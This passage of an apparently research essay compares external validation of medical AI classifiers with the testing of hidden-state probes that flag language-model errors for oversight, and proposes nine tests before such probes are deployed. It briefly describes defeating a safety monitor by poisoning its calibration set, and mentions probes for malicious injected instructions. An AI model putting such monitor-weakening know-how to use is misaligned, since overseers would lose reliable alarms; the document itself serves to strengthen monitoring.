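| Prostate MRI | 96% → 95% | 32% → 33% | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| Nose and throat MRI | 80% → 74% | 9% → 7% | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Neck CT | 85% → 86% | 6% → 30% | not given |

The review's conclusion that false alarms are the main problem outside the original hospital depends on the neck CT study alone. The external patients in that study were older, and only 50 had no fracture, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. In the chest and the nose and throat studies, the classifiers raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease, as one would expect if the scores had shifted downwards against a fixed threshold. With so few studies, the table is better evidence that the operating point can move in either direction than that it usually moves in one direction.

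Some reviews compare different studies instead of following each model from one dataset to another. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) found a pooled AUROC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. For an eye disease, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between studies with and without external validation. These comparisons are weak evidence about transfer because researchers with a robust model may be more willing to test it elsewhere. External testing seems common in some newer work. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), 8 of 13 studies included external patients, although only one was prospective.

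A small average fall can also hide near-chance performance on one dataset. Across six models, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes had an average AUROC of 0.777 on TriviaQA and 0.730 on the five external datasets. That is a fall of 6%, the same as in the radiology review, but the average on GSM8K, one of the five, was only 0.56.

### Chest X-ray models that held up

Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) provide an encouraging counterexample in *CheXternal*. They tested eight models that different groups had trained on chest X-rays from Stanford for a public competition. They ran the models unchanged on 420 images from NIH, one of the hospitals in the pneumonia study, and compared the models with radiologists on five findings.

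Their measure was Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. With TP and FP for the numbers of true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives, it is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

| Finding | Models, Stanford | Models, NIH | Radiologists, Stanford | Radiologists, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
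| Average of five | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.492 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.336 | 0.551 | 0.359 | 0.455 |

The models did as well as the radiologists at Stanford and slightly better at NIH, where the average difference was 0.041 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.072). The models' average score was stable, but their scores on individual conditions changed a lot in both directions. On enlarged hearts their score fell by 0.126. The radiologists' score also fell, by 0.074, so the NIH images were probably harder to judge, and poor transfer may not explain the whole drop. The models' scores alone couldn't show this, though the comparison is rough because different radiologists read the two sets.

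The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) depends on how common the disease is. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an MCC of 0.45 if 5% of patients have the disease and 0.70 if half of them do. The NIH sample contained at least 50 cases of each finding by design, so a steady MCC doesn't prove that the models' operating points stayed the same.

Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that newer models generalise better because their training datasets are larger and better. That is plausible, although the test was retrospective and covered only one new hospital. All eight models did worse, by an average of 0.036, when a physician photographed the Stanford X-rays on a computer screen with a smartphone, a change that seems trivial to a person. The patients and diagnoses were the same, so doing well at a new hospital did not guarantee that a model would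 do as well when the images were captured differently.

### What a passed test proves

Researchers disagree about what they can conclude from external validation, but both sides agree that an internal test is not enough.

Many reviewers treat external validation as a minimum requirement. *Utility of artificial intelligence in predicting clinical outcomes of angiographic procedures* (2026) calls results from independent patients a minimum standard because an algorithm may have learned one institution's coding habits or image processing. The strictest standard in *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026), a review of models for an infection in dialysis patients, is more demanding. It includes a prospective external test, complete calibration results and evidence that patients benefit, and no model in the review met it.

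Van Calster and colleagues object to the word "validated" because patients, and the ways staff measure and record things, differ between hospitals and change over time. They also question some journals' rule that a paper on a new model must include an external validation, because researchers can pick a favourable one. If a predictor works well at only 30% of hospitals, a team that can try it at five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one good result to publish.

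More tests help, but they can't remove the uncertainty about the next site. If results vary between sites along a bell curve, a rough 95% prediction interval is:

result at the next site ≈ average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the uncertainty in the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true results across sites. With an average AUROC of 0.80, a τ of 0.05 and an SE of 0.02, the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.91. Even with so many tests that SE is practically zero, the interval still runs from 0.70 to 0.90. The formula also assumes that the next site resembles the ones already tested.

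A failed test is also ambiguous. Across 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in external data. After adjusting for differences between the patients, it was 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the test patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. Similarly, an error probe may score lower on uniformly difficult questions even if it is no worse than before.

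*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) goes further, proposing that each hospital test a predictor on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. The hospital would start with historical data, if it has them, then test the predictor in silent mode and use the results to adjust it. Youssef and colleagues argue that predictors that use information about how a hospital operates should not be expected to work everywhere. They would question how a tool that forecasts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also point to a widely criticised tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose developer responded by announcing that it would tune the tool to each hospital.

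Local testing can also miss shortcuts, however. Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture classifier would have passed a local test, even though its good score came mainly from patient details and hospital procedures such as the choice of scanner. Repeated tests might catch the problem after the hospital bought new scanners, but only once the classifier had already begun to fail. An external test is more likely to expose such a shortcut in advance, at least when the shortcut doesn't also work at the new hospital.

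Local tests also need many cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, that means 10,000 to 20,000 patients, and a small hospital may take years to see them.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) takes what is probably the most sensible position, which is to match the tests to the intended use and the consequences of a mistake. A hospital that builds a predictor for itself may need later local data and a silent trial more than results from abroad. Tests at several institutions become much more important if the predictor is to be used elsewhere. *From bedside to bench* (2026) similarly calls external validation essential for use beyond the original setting, but says no tool is ever fully validated.

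### What the guidelines require

Four guidelines cover much of this work, and they mostly govern how researchers report or appraise a study. A study can meet them even if its predictor is not ready for use.

- TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist of 27 items, divided into 52 subitems, for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, ask researchers to describe how the test data differ from the development data, how they chose any threshold, how many cases they had, and whether they recalibrated the model. Performance figures need confidence intervals. Researchers should report variation between hospitals if they examined it, so a study of one hospital can still comply.
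- PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging a study's quality, its risk of bias and how well it applies to a given use. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, updated an earlier version from 2019. As *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (2026) describes it, the tool has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.
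- CLAIM is a checklist for AI in medical imaging. In the 2024 update, Tejani and Klontzas (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage the word "validation" as ambiguous and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.
- STARD-AI, from 2025, covers reports of diagnostic accuracy, in which researchers compare an AI system's results with a reference diagnosis. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes that its AI-specific items make it long and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors.

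In machine learning, "validation" data are often used to tune a model, whereas in medicine "validation" can mean the final test. Collins and colleagues also avoid the word and write "evaluation" instead. A "validation AUROC" in a probe paper could refer to either, and a score on tuning data will usually be too high.

PROBAST+AI's division between model development and evaluation would also suit probes. Researchers may train a probe on badly confounded data and then test it carefully, or train it well and test it on a dataset they had already used to choose the layer. A reader should know which of these happened. But TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a predictor that doesn't work outside its original setting.

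### How far the comparison with probes goes

In some ways, a probe is easier to validate than a medical classifier. Retraining one for a new dataset takes little computing and, as Srey and colleagues found, no more than a few hundred labelled answers. Test data are also easier to get, because a model can answer thousands of new questions on request, while a hospital has to wait for patients. By the rule of thumb for medical tests, testing a probe on a model with a 2% error rate requires about 5,000 to 10,000 answers, which takes little work if the questions have reference answers.

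Researchers can also run experiments that no hospital could, such as putting the same question to a model a hundred times. This makes the repeated local tests proposed by Youssef and colleagues more practical for probes than for hospitals. However, a retrained probe is a new predictor, so the old probe's external results no longer apply.

The model a probe monitors changes much faster than patients do. EuroSCORE's overestimate took ten years to grow from modest to large, while a single model update can make a fixed probe's alarms unreliable. Hospitals get no notice when their patients gradually become older or sicker, but developers know when they update a model, so they can test the probe before release.

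Using a predictor can also change what it predicts. If doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, some of the predicted deaths won't happen, and the predictor will look wrong. Something similar could happen if developers trained a model on the errors that a probe flagged. The remaining errors would mostly be ones the probe misses, so its true-positive rate would fall. A developer who retrains this way can't rely on the earlier test results.

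The range of tasks is a more serious difference. A pneumonia classifier looks for pneumonia at every hospital, but people may ask a general assistant about tax law, a software bug and a drug interaction. Moving a probe from trivia to multi-step mathematics is more like using the pneumonia classifier to find hip fractures than like moving it to another hospital. The modest average falls in the radiology reviews are therefore little help in predicting how a probe will do on an unfamiliar task. They are more useful for a narrow use, such as an agent that fixes bugs in one company's software, where an overseer can sample the work and test the probe on it.

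Repeated testing also depends on knowing the correct answers, which can be difficult in medicine too. In the RAISE review, 66% of studies took their labels from radiology reports and only 9% from pathology, which is usually the better standard. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52. But doctors can often order another test or see how the patient does. Some model answers can also be checked later, for example when someone runs the code or a forecast comes due. Nobody has a reliable way to check others, including some for which an overseer would most want a probe. Neither an external test nor a local one can measure a probe's error rate on those answers, however many more the model produces.

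## Tests a probe should pass before it is used for oversight

Evidence from probes and medicine supports a fairly demanding standard. Researchers have published most of its parts, but separately, and often for probes that detect something other than errors. The nine tests below combine these parts for error probes.

All nine tests depend on accurate labels, so someone should first check a sample of them by hand. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, required 95% agreement between their automatic grading and a human check of 200 answers. They got 97.5%, and all five disagreements were correct mathematics answers that the grader had rejected over formatting.

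1. Write down the intended use: the model version, the tasks, the kinds of error that matter, and what happens when an alarm goes off. The statement passes if an outsider could use it to decide whether a given test is relevant. Without it, a probe tested on trivia can gradually become a general "hallucination detector". Writing it takes a few hours. Gao already recommends something similar, a contract with eight fields, which also fixes when the probe reads the model and whether alarms count per answer or per task. The list of error kinds is an addition, inferred from how unevenly probes detect them.

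2. Audit the probe for confounders. It should beat the best text baseline by a margin fixed in advance. Then give a second classifier only the probe's scores for right answers and ask which of two datasets each answer came from. An AUROC above about 0.6 needs an explanation, although one dataset may simply have harder questions. These checks catch probes that recognise wording or source, and they need little computing and no new labels. Text baselines are in print. Ghosh and colleagues required one for probes that predict whether a model's sampled answers will disagree. At the earliest layer where each probe worked, the baseline scored higher in 12 of 24 cases. The source check is inferred from the pneumonia studies.

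3. Run a matched test, with right and wrong answers balanced on dataset, format and length. If the probe will choose between answers to one question, compare answers within questions too. The lower end of the 95% interval for AUROC should be above 0.5. This guards against known confounders that a weak text baseline may have missed. The cost is extra sampling and a smaller test set. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, recommend matched controls for probes that detect malicious instructions. Their probe recognised screenshots with a malicious banner almost perfectly, but when they compared these with the same banner full of gibberish, the result was compatible with chance.

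4. Test on at least five external datasets that cover the main kinds of task. Choose them before seeing any results and report each one separately. The probe passes if even the worst result is good enough for the intended use. Otherwise the statement of use should exclude that task. This guards against favourable selection and against averages that hide a failure. Five successes are still modest evidence, because a probe that fails on 30% of tasks would pass five random ones 17% of the time. Most of the cost is labelling. Fixing the rules in advance is in print, and Ghosh and colleagues did so. Reporting the worst case is inferred from results such as the trivia probes' near-chance scores on GSM8K. Researchers should also look for overlap with the training data: Gao found that 207 of 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set.

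5. Measure the operating point and calibration at the error rate expected in use, with the threshold already fixed. The probe passes if its true-positive rate, false-positive rate and precision meet the stated requirements after allowing for uncertainty. This catches probes that rank answers well but raise useless alarms. It needs hundreds of labelled errors and at least as many right answers. Gao recommends most of this for probes, and the medical guidelines ask for similar figures.

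6. Report results for each kind of error. Every kind named in the statement should meet the required true-positive rate. This matters most for confident mistakes, which other checks tend to miss. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can be wrong with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. The test is expensive because each kind needs its own sample, and sorting errors into kinds may take dozens of repeated answers. Some studies report such results, but the requirement is inferred from them.

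7. Compare the probe with cheaper signals, such as token probabilities, answer length and the model's verdict on its own answer. Adding the probe to these signals should catch more errors for the same number of alarms. Otherwise the overseer is maintaining a probe for information already in the output. The comparison is cheap because it reuses the same labelled answers. Gao recommends it and adds that both sides should use only information available at the same moment.

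8. Repeat the threshold and calibration tests after each model update, and require the same marks as before. This catches the shifts that leave AUROC unchanged. Error probes need new labels each time. Shire and Kim recommend revalidation, as do other groups they cite. They also show why the calibration set needs protection. When they replaced 1% of the stored harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Wrong answers mislabelled as right could do the same to an error probe by accident.

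9. Show that alarms improve decisions. Run the same tasks with and without alarms and compare the final outcomes. The probe passes if the interval for the improvement lies above zero. This guards against accurate alarms that people ignore or that disrupt good work. It is usually the most expensive test, since it involves real reviewers or agents. Pilot tests of this kind are in print for agents, and medicine has long used trials for the same purpose.

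### Accurate alarms that make results worse

A probe that has passed the other eight tests still needs the last one, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model to predict when agents would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent's success rate on questions that require several facts fell from 64% to below 39% under every version of this setup.

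Their formula for the effect of alarms is:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Alarms raise an agent's success rate only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *p* is the failure rate without alarms, *r* is the share of those failures that alarms turn into successes, and *d* is the share of successes that alarms turn into failures. Suppose *r* is 50% and *d* is 10%. Alarms then raise the success rate by 8 percentage points for an agent that fails 30% of the time. They lower it by 4 points for an agent that fails 10% of the time, so an alarm that helps at first can become harmful as the agent improves.

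Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot with 50 tasks. In a simulated household where one agent failed 89% of the time, the pilot gave an *r* of about 12% and a *d* of about 56%. With those values, alarms should help whenever the failure rate exceeds 82%. On the full set of 202 tasks, alarms raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs, only 16 of which succeeded without alarms, so *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. Even at 77%, the break-even point would be about 87%, just below the agent's failure rate. If the break-even point and the failure rate were closer, the pilot would need more runs.

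People may make better use of alarms than agents do. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, asked 12 people questions about fictional company documents and gave them AI-written answers, some with planted errors. Their replies were correct 78.1% of the time without highlighting, 84.4% with suspect sentences highlighted in one colour, and 87.5% with separate colours for contradicted and unsupported claims. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy further (86.9%), but participants still tended to rank the more detailed versions as more useful. Surveying reviewers is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

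The highlights came from GPT-5, which labelled 96.5% of sentences correctly, so a typical error probe would probably help less. Accuracy was lower in an exploratory test with deliberately reversed labels. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that the level of detail at which a system shows uncertainty also affects how much people check its answers and rely on them.

### Where the pass marks come from

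Two 2026 studies use a margin of 0.05 AUROC over a baseline. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it to exceed the sampling error in their results, which was typically about ±0.024. They counted a high score as validated only if it beat their text-similarity control by more than 0.05 and the lower end of its interval was above 0.80.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* also fixed the margin in advance. With nearly 120,000 held-out attempts, the interval for its main 8B probe's gain over the text baseline ran only from 0.032 to 0.040, so sampling error can't explain the margin, which is a judgement about how large a gain is worth having.

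Nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of such a threshold. A second classifier in that study, which distinguished two kinds of failure, beat its best baseline by 0.055 on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model. Only the 8B result passed, although the intervals for both included the 0.05 threshold.

The practical value of a fixed AUROC margin also depends on the starting AUROC. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate. Raising AUROC from 0.77 to 0.82 then raises the true-positive rate from 27% to 36%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the true-positive rate from 57% to 75%, twice the gain. The margin is better set as a number of extra errors caught at the threshold in use.

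Gao required a true-positive rate of 80% at each false-alarm limit, but described this as a rule for that project, not a universal one. Two monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, they caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they were built to detect.

An overseer can instead base the passing mark on the effort of checking and the harm of missed errors. Checking an answer is worthwhile if its probability of error, multiplied by the harm a missed error would do, exceeds the effort of the check. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error takes 100 minutes to repair, checking flagged answers saves time when more than 5% of them are wrong. If the error could be a dangerous drug dose, low precision is acceptable and the true-positive rate matters much more.

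Low calibration error is not enough by itself. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among sampled answers. But stated confidence was well calibrated largely because it stayed near the average success rate. A measure called resolution reveals the difference:

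resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − ō)²

In the formula, the *N* predictions are grouped by similar probability. Group *k* has n_k answers, of which a share o_k are right, and ō is the share right overall. Resolution was 0.032 for stated confidence, 0.052 for a probe and 0.064 for agreement. Always predicting the average is calibrated but gives a resolution of 0, so a calibration result should be reported with resolution or AUROC.

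### How many labelled errors a test needs

Suppose a probe's true-positive rate (called sensitivity in medicine) is about 80%, and an overseer wants to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of labelled errors needed is:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

The test needs about 250 errors. With 100 errors, the margin of error would be about eight points, and with the 38 unsafe cases in one of Gao's tests, it would be about 13. The number of answers to label depends on the error rate. The last column assumes three equally common kinds of error, with about 250 errors of each.

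| Error rate | Answers for 250 errors | Answers for 250 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 75,000 |

Labelling only the flagged answers won't work, because the errors that the probe misses are among the others.

Several errors on the same question also provide less evidence than the same number on different questions. If each question contributes *m* errors, and *c* is the correlation between the probe's successes on them, the required number of errors is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*. With four errors per question and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from 246 errors to 615. Li and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate intervals, since the steps within a task are not independent.

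A probe that only just meets a requirement will often fail the test by chance. If the lower end of the confidence interval must reach 75%, a probe with a true rate of 80% will pass a 250-error test only about half the time. To pass reliably, the developer needs a better probe or a larger test.

### One published probe against the list

The main probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reads a long solution to a mathematics problem and predicts whether the final answer is right. The study is unusually careful and doesn't propose the probe for deployment, so a missing test is not a fault in the paper. These are the results for the 8B model:

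| Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Defines the model, problems and kinds of failure, but no action on an alarm | Incomplete |
| Confounder audit | Gain of 0.036 over the text baseline, below the 0.05 margin; no source prediction | Fails |
| Matched test | AUROC of 0.72 after adjustment for five variables; no matched set | Untested |
| External datasets | Training and test problems come from the same collection | Untested |
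| Calibration | Average gap of 0.024 between predicted and observed rates | Passes |
| Operating point | Catches about 22% of errors at a threshold of 0.5; no false-positive rate given | Fails an 80% mark |
| Error types | Misses 47% to 81%, depending on the kind | Fails an 80% mark |
| Cheaper signals | No comparison with output confidence for this task | Untested |
| Model updates | None | Untested |
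| Better decisions | None | Untested |

The calibration result comes from new problems with nearly the same error rate as the training data, about 17%, so it may not hold elsewhere. The adjusted AUROC is also encouraging: the probe kept about 70% of its advantage over chance after the researchers removed the linear effect of solution length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number.

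The 22% figure combines the published miss rates for the three kinds of failure. A lower threshold would catch more errors but raise many more false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the errors would mean flagging about 35% of the correct solutions, and two thirds of all alarms would be false.

Some of the missing tests would take little effort. Nearly every problem has four attempts, so the researchers could compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. About a tenth of the problems come from a separate competition dataset. The researchers could retrain the probe on the rest and use that tenth as a first, rather easy external test.

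On this evidence, the probe could help decide which solutions to similar problems to check again, especially when combined with the text features. The evidence does not justify using it to block answers or to argue that a model's reasoning is safe.

### Matching the demands to the use

Sorting answers for review requires the least evidence. A reviewer who can check 100 answers a day benefits if the probe puts more errors among those 100 than a simpler signal would. The probe needs a statement of use, a text baseline, a comparison with simpler signals, and a test on recent answers from the same queue. It can rely on question difficulty, and a small random check after each update may be enough. But reviewers should keep checking some unflagged answers, because if they stop, the probe is in effect approving those answers, which requires much stronger evidence.

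Blocking outputs is riskier because a false alarm withholds a correct answer from a user, often without human review. The developer needs a firm upper limit on the false-alarm rate for each main kind of task. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read only visible text had an overall false-alarm rate of 2.7%, but both false alarms were among the 14 safe cases involving the chat program Slack. If the model tries again after a block, the probe must also pass a within-question test, or it may keep blocking every answer to a hard question. The developer should repeat the threshold test before each update goes live and run a pilot to measure the effect on outcomes.

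A probe needs the most testing when a developer uses it to support a claim that a model is safe, because the absence of alarms then counts as evidence. Suppose a probe raises no alarms on 1,000 independent answers. If it catches 80% of errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/(1,000 × 0.8), or 0.4%. If it catches only 20% of the errors that matter, the upper bound rises to 1.5%. The developer should therefore run all nine tests and base the claim on the lowest true-positive rate for any relevant kind of error.

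Li and colleagues suggest writing down which claims a result supports and which it doesn't. Their probe's high score supports the claim that it distinguishes clean pages from attacked ones in their test, but not that it detects malicious content. Gao sorts claims into three levels, from showing that activations contain a signal to showing that an alarm works in practice. Gao tested monitors in four settings, and none supported a claim at the highest level.

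A probe used as a training signal must be validated again on the trained model, because training can change both the model's errors and the activations the probe reads.

### Objections

Labels account for most of the cost of meeting this standard, which many developers will say is too high. But one labelled set can serve several tests, since the text baseline, the operating point and the comparison with cheaper signals are different calculations on the same answers. Labels can also be cheap for code, where *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) takes them from benchmark test suites.

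The objection is stronger when people have to judge each answer. At five minutes each, 5,000 answers take more than 400 hours, and a small team can't repeat that after every update. The team can run the text baseline first, drop a probe that fails, and use one that passes only to sort answers for review. A company that uses a probe to block answers for millions of users has less excuse for skipping the tests, because the harm its mistakes do to other people far outweighs the work of testing.

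Youssef and colleagues argue that only local performance matters for hospitals, and their argument mostly holds for a probe that checks one company's bug fixes. Tests on trivia or medical questions would reveal little about such a probe, and a later batch of the company's own work could replace the five external datasets. The confounder audit and matched test are still necessary, because local tests can miss a shortcut such as recognising the software project that produces most of the failures.

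The hardest objection is that nobody knows the truth for the tasks where overseers most need help. Agreement among sampled answers is a poor substitute, because a probe trained on it learns to predict consistency, and models can repeat the same mistake every time. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) points out that measures of uncertainty are useful only when validated against ground truth.

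Researchers can't directly measure a probe's accuracy on questions nobody can check, but they can gather partial evidence. They can train the probe on easy questions and test it on hard ones whose answers specialists know but the overseers don't. They can also record its scores on forecasts or predicted experimental results, then compare them with the outcomes. Steady performance as the questions get harder is some reason to trust the probe slightly beyond the hardest questions tested. If performance falls steadily, the overseer should expect it to be worse on the questions nobody can check.

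An overseer who hasn't measured a probe's true-positive rate can still use the probe to choose which uncheckable answers to examine more closely, since following a weak signal may be better than choosing at random. But the overseer should not treat a lack of alarms on such answers as evidence that they are correct.
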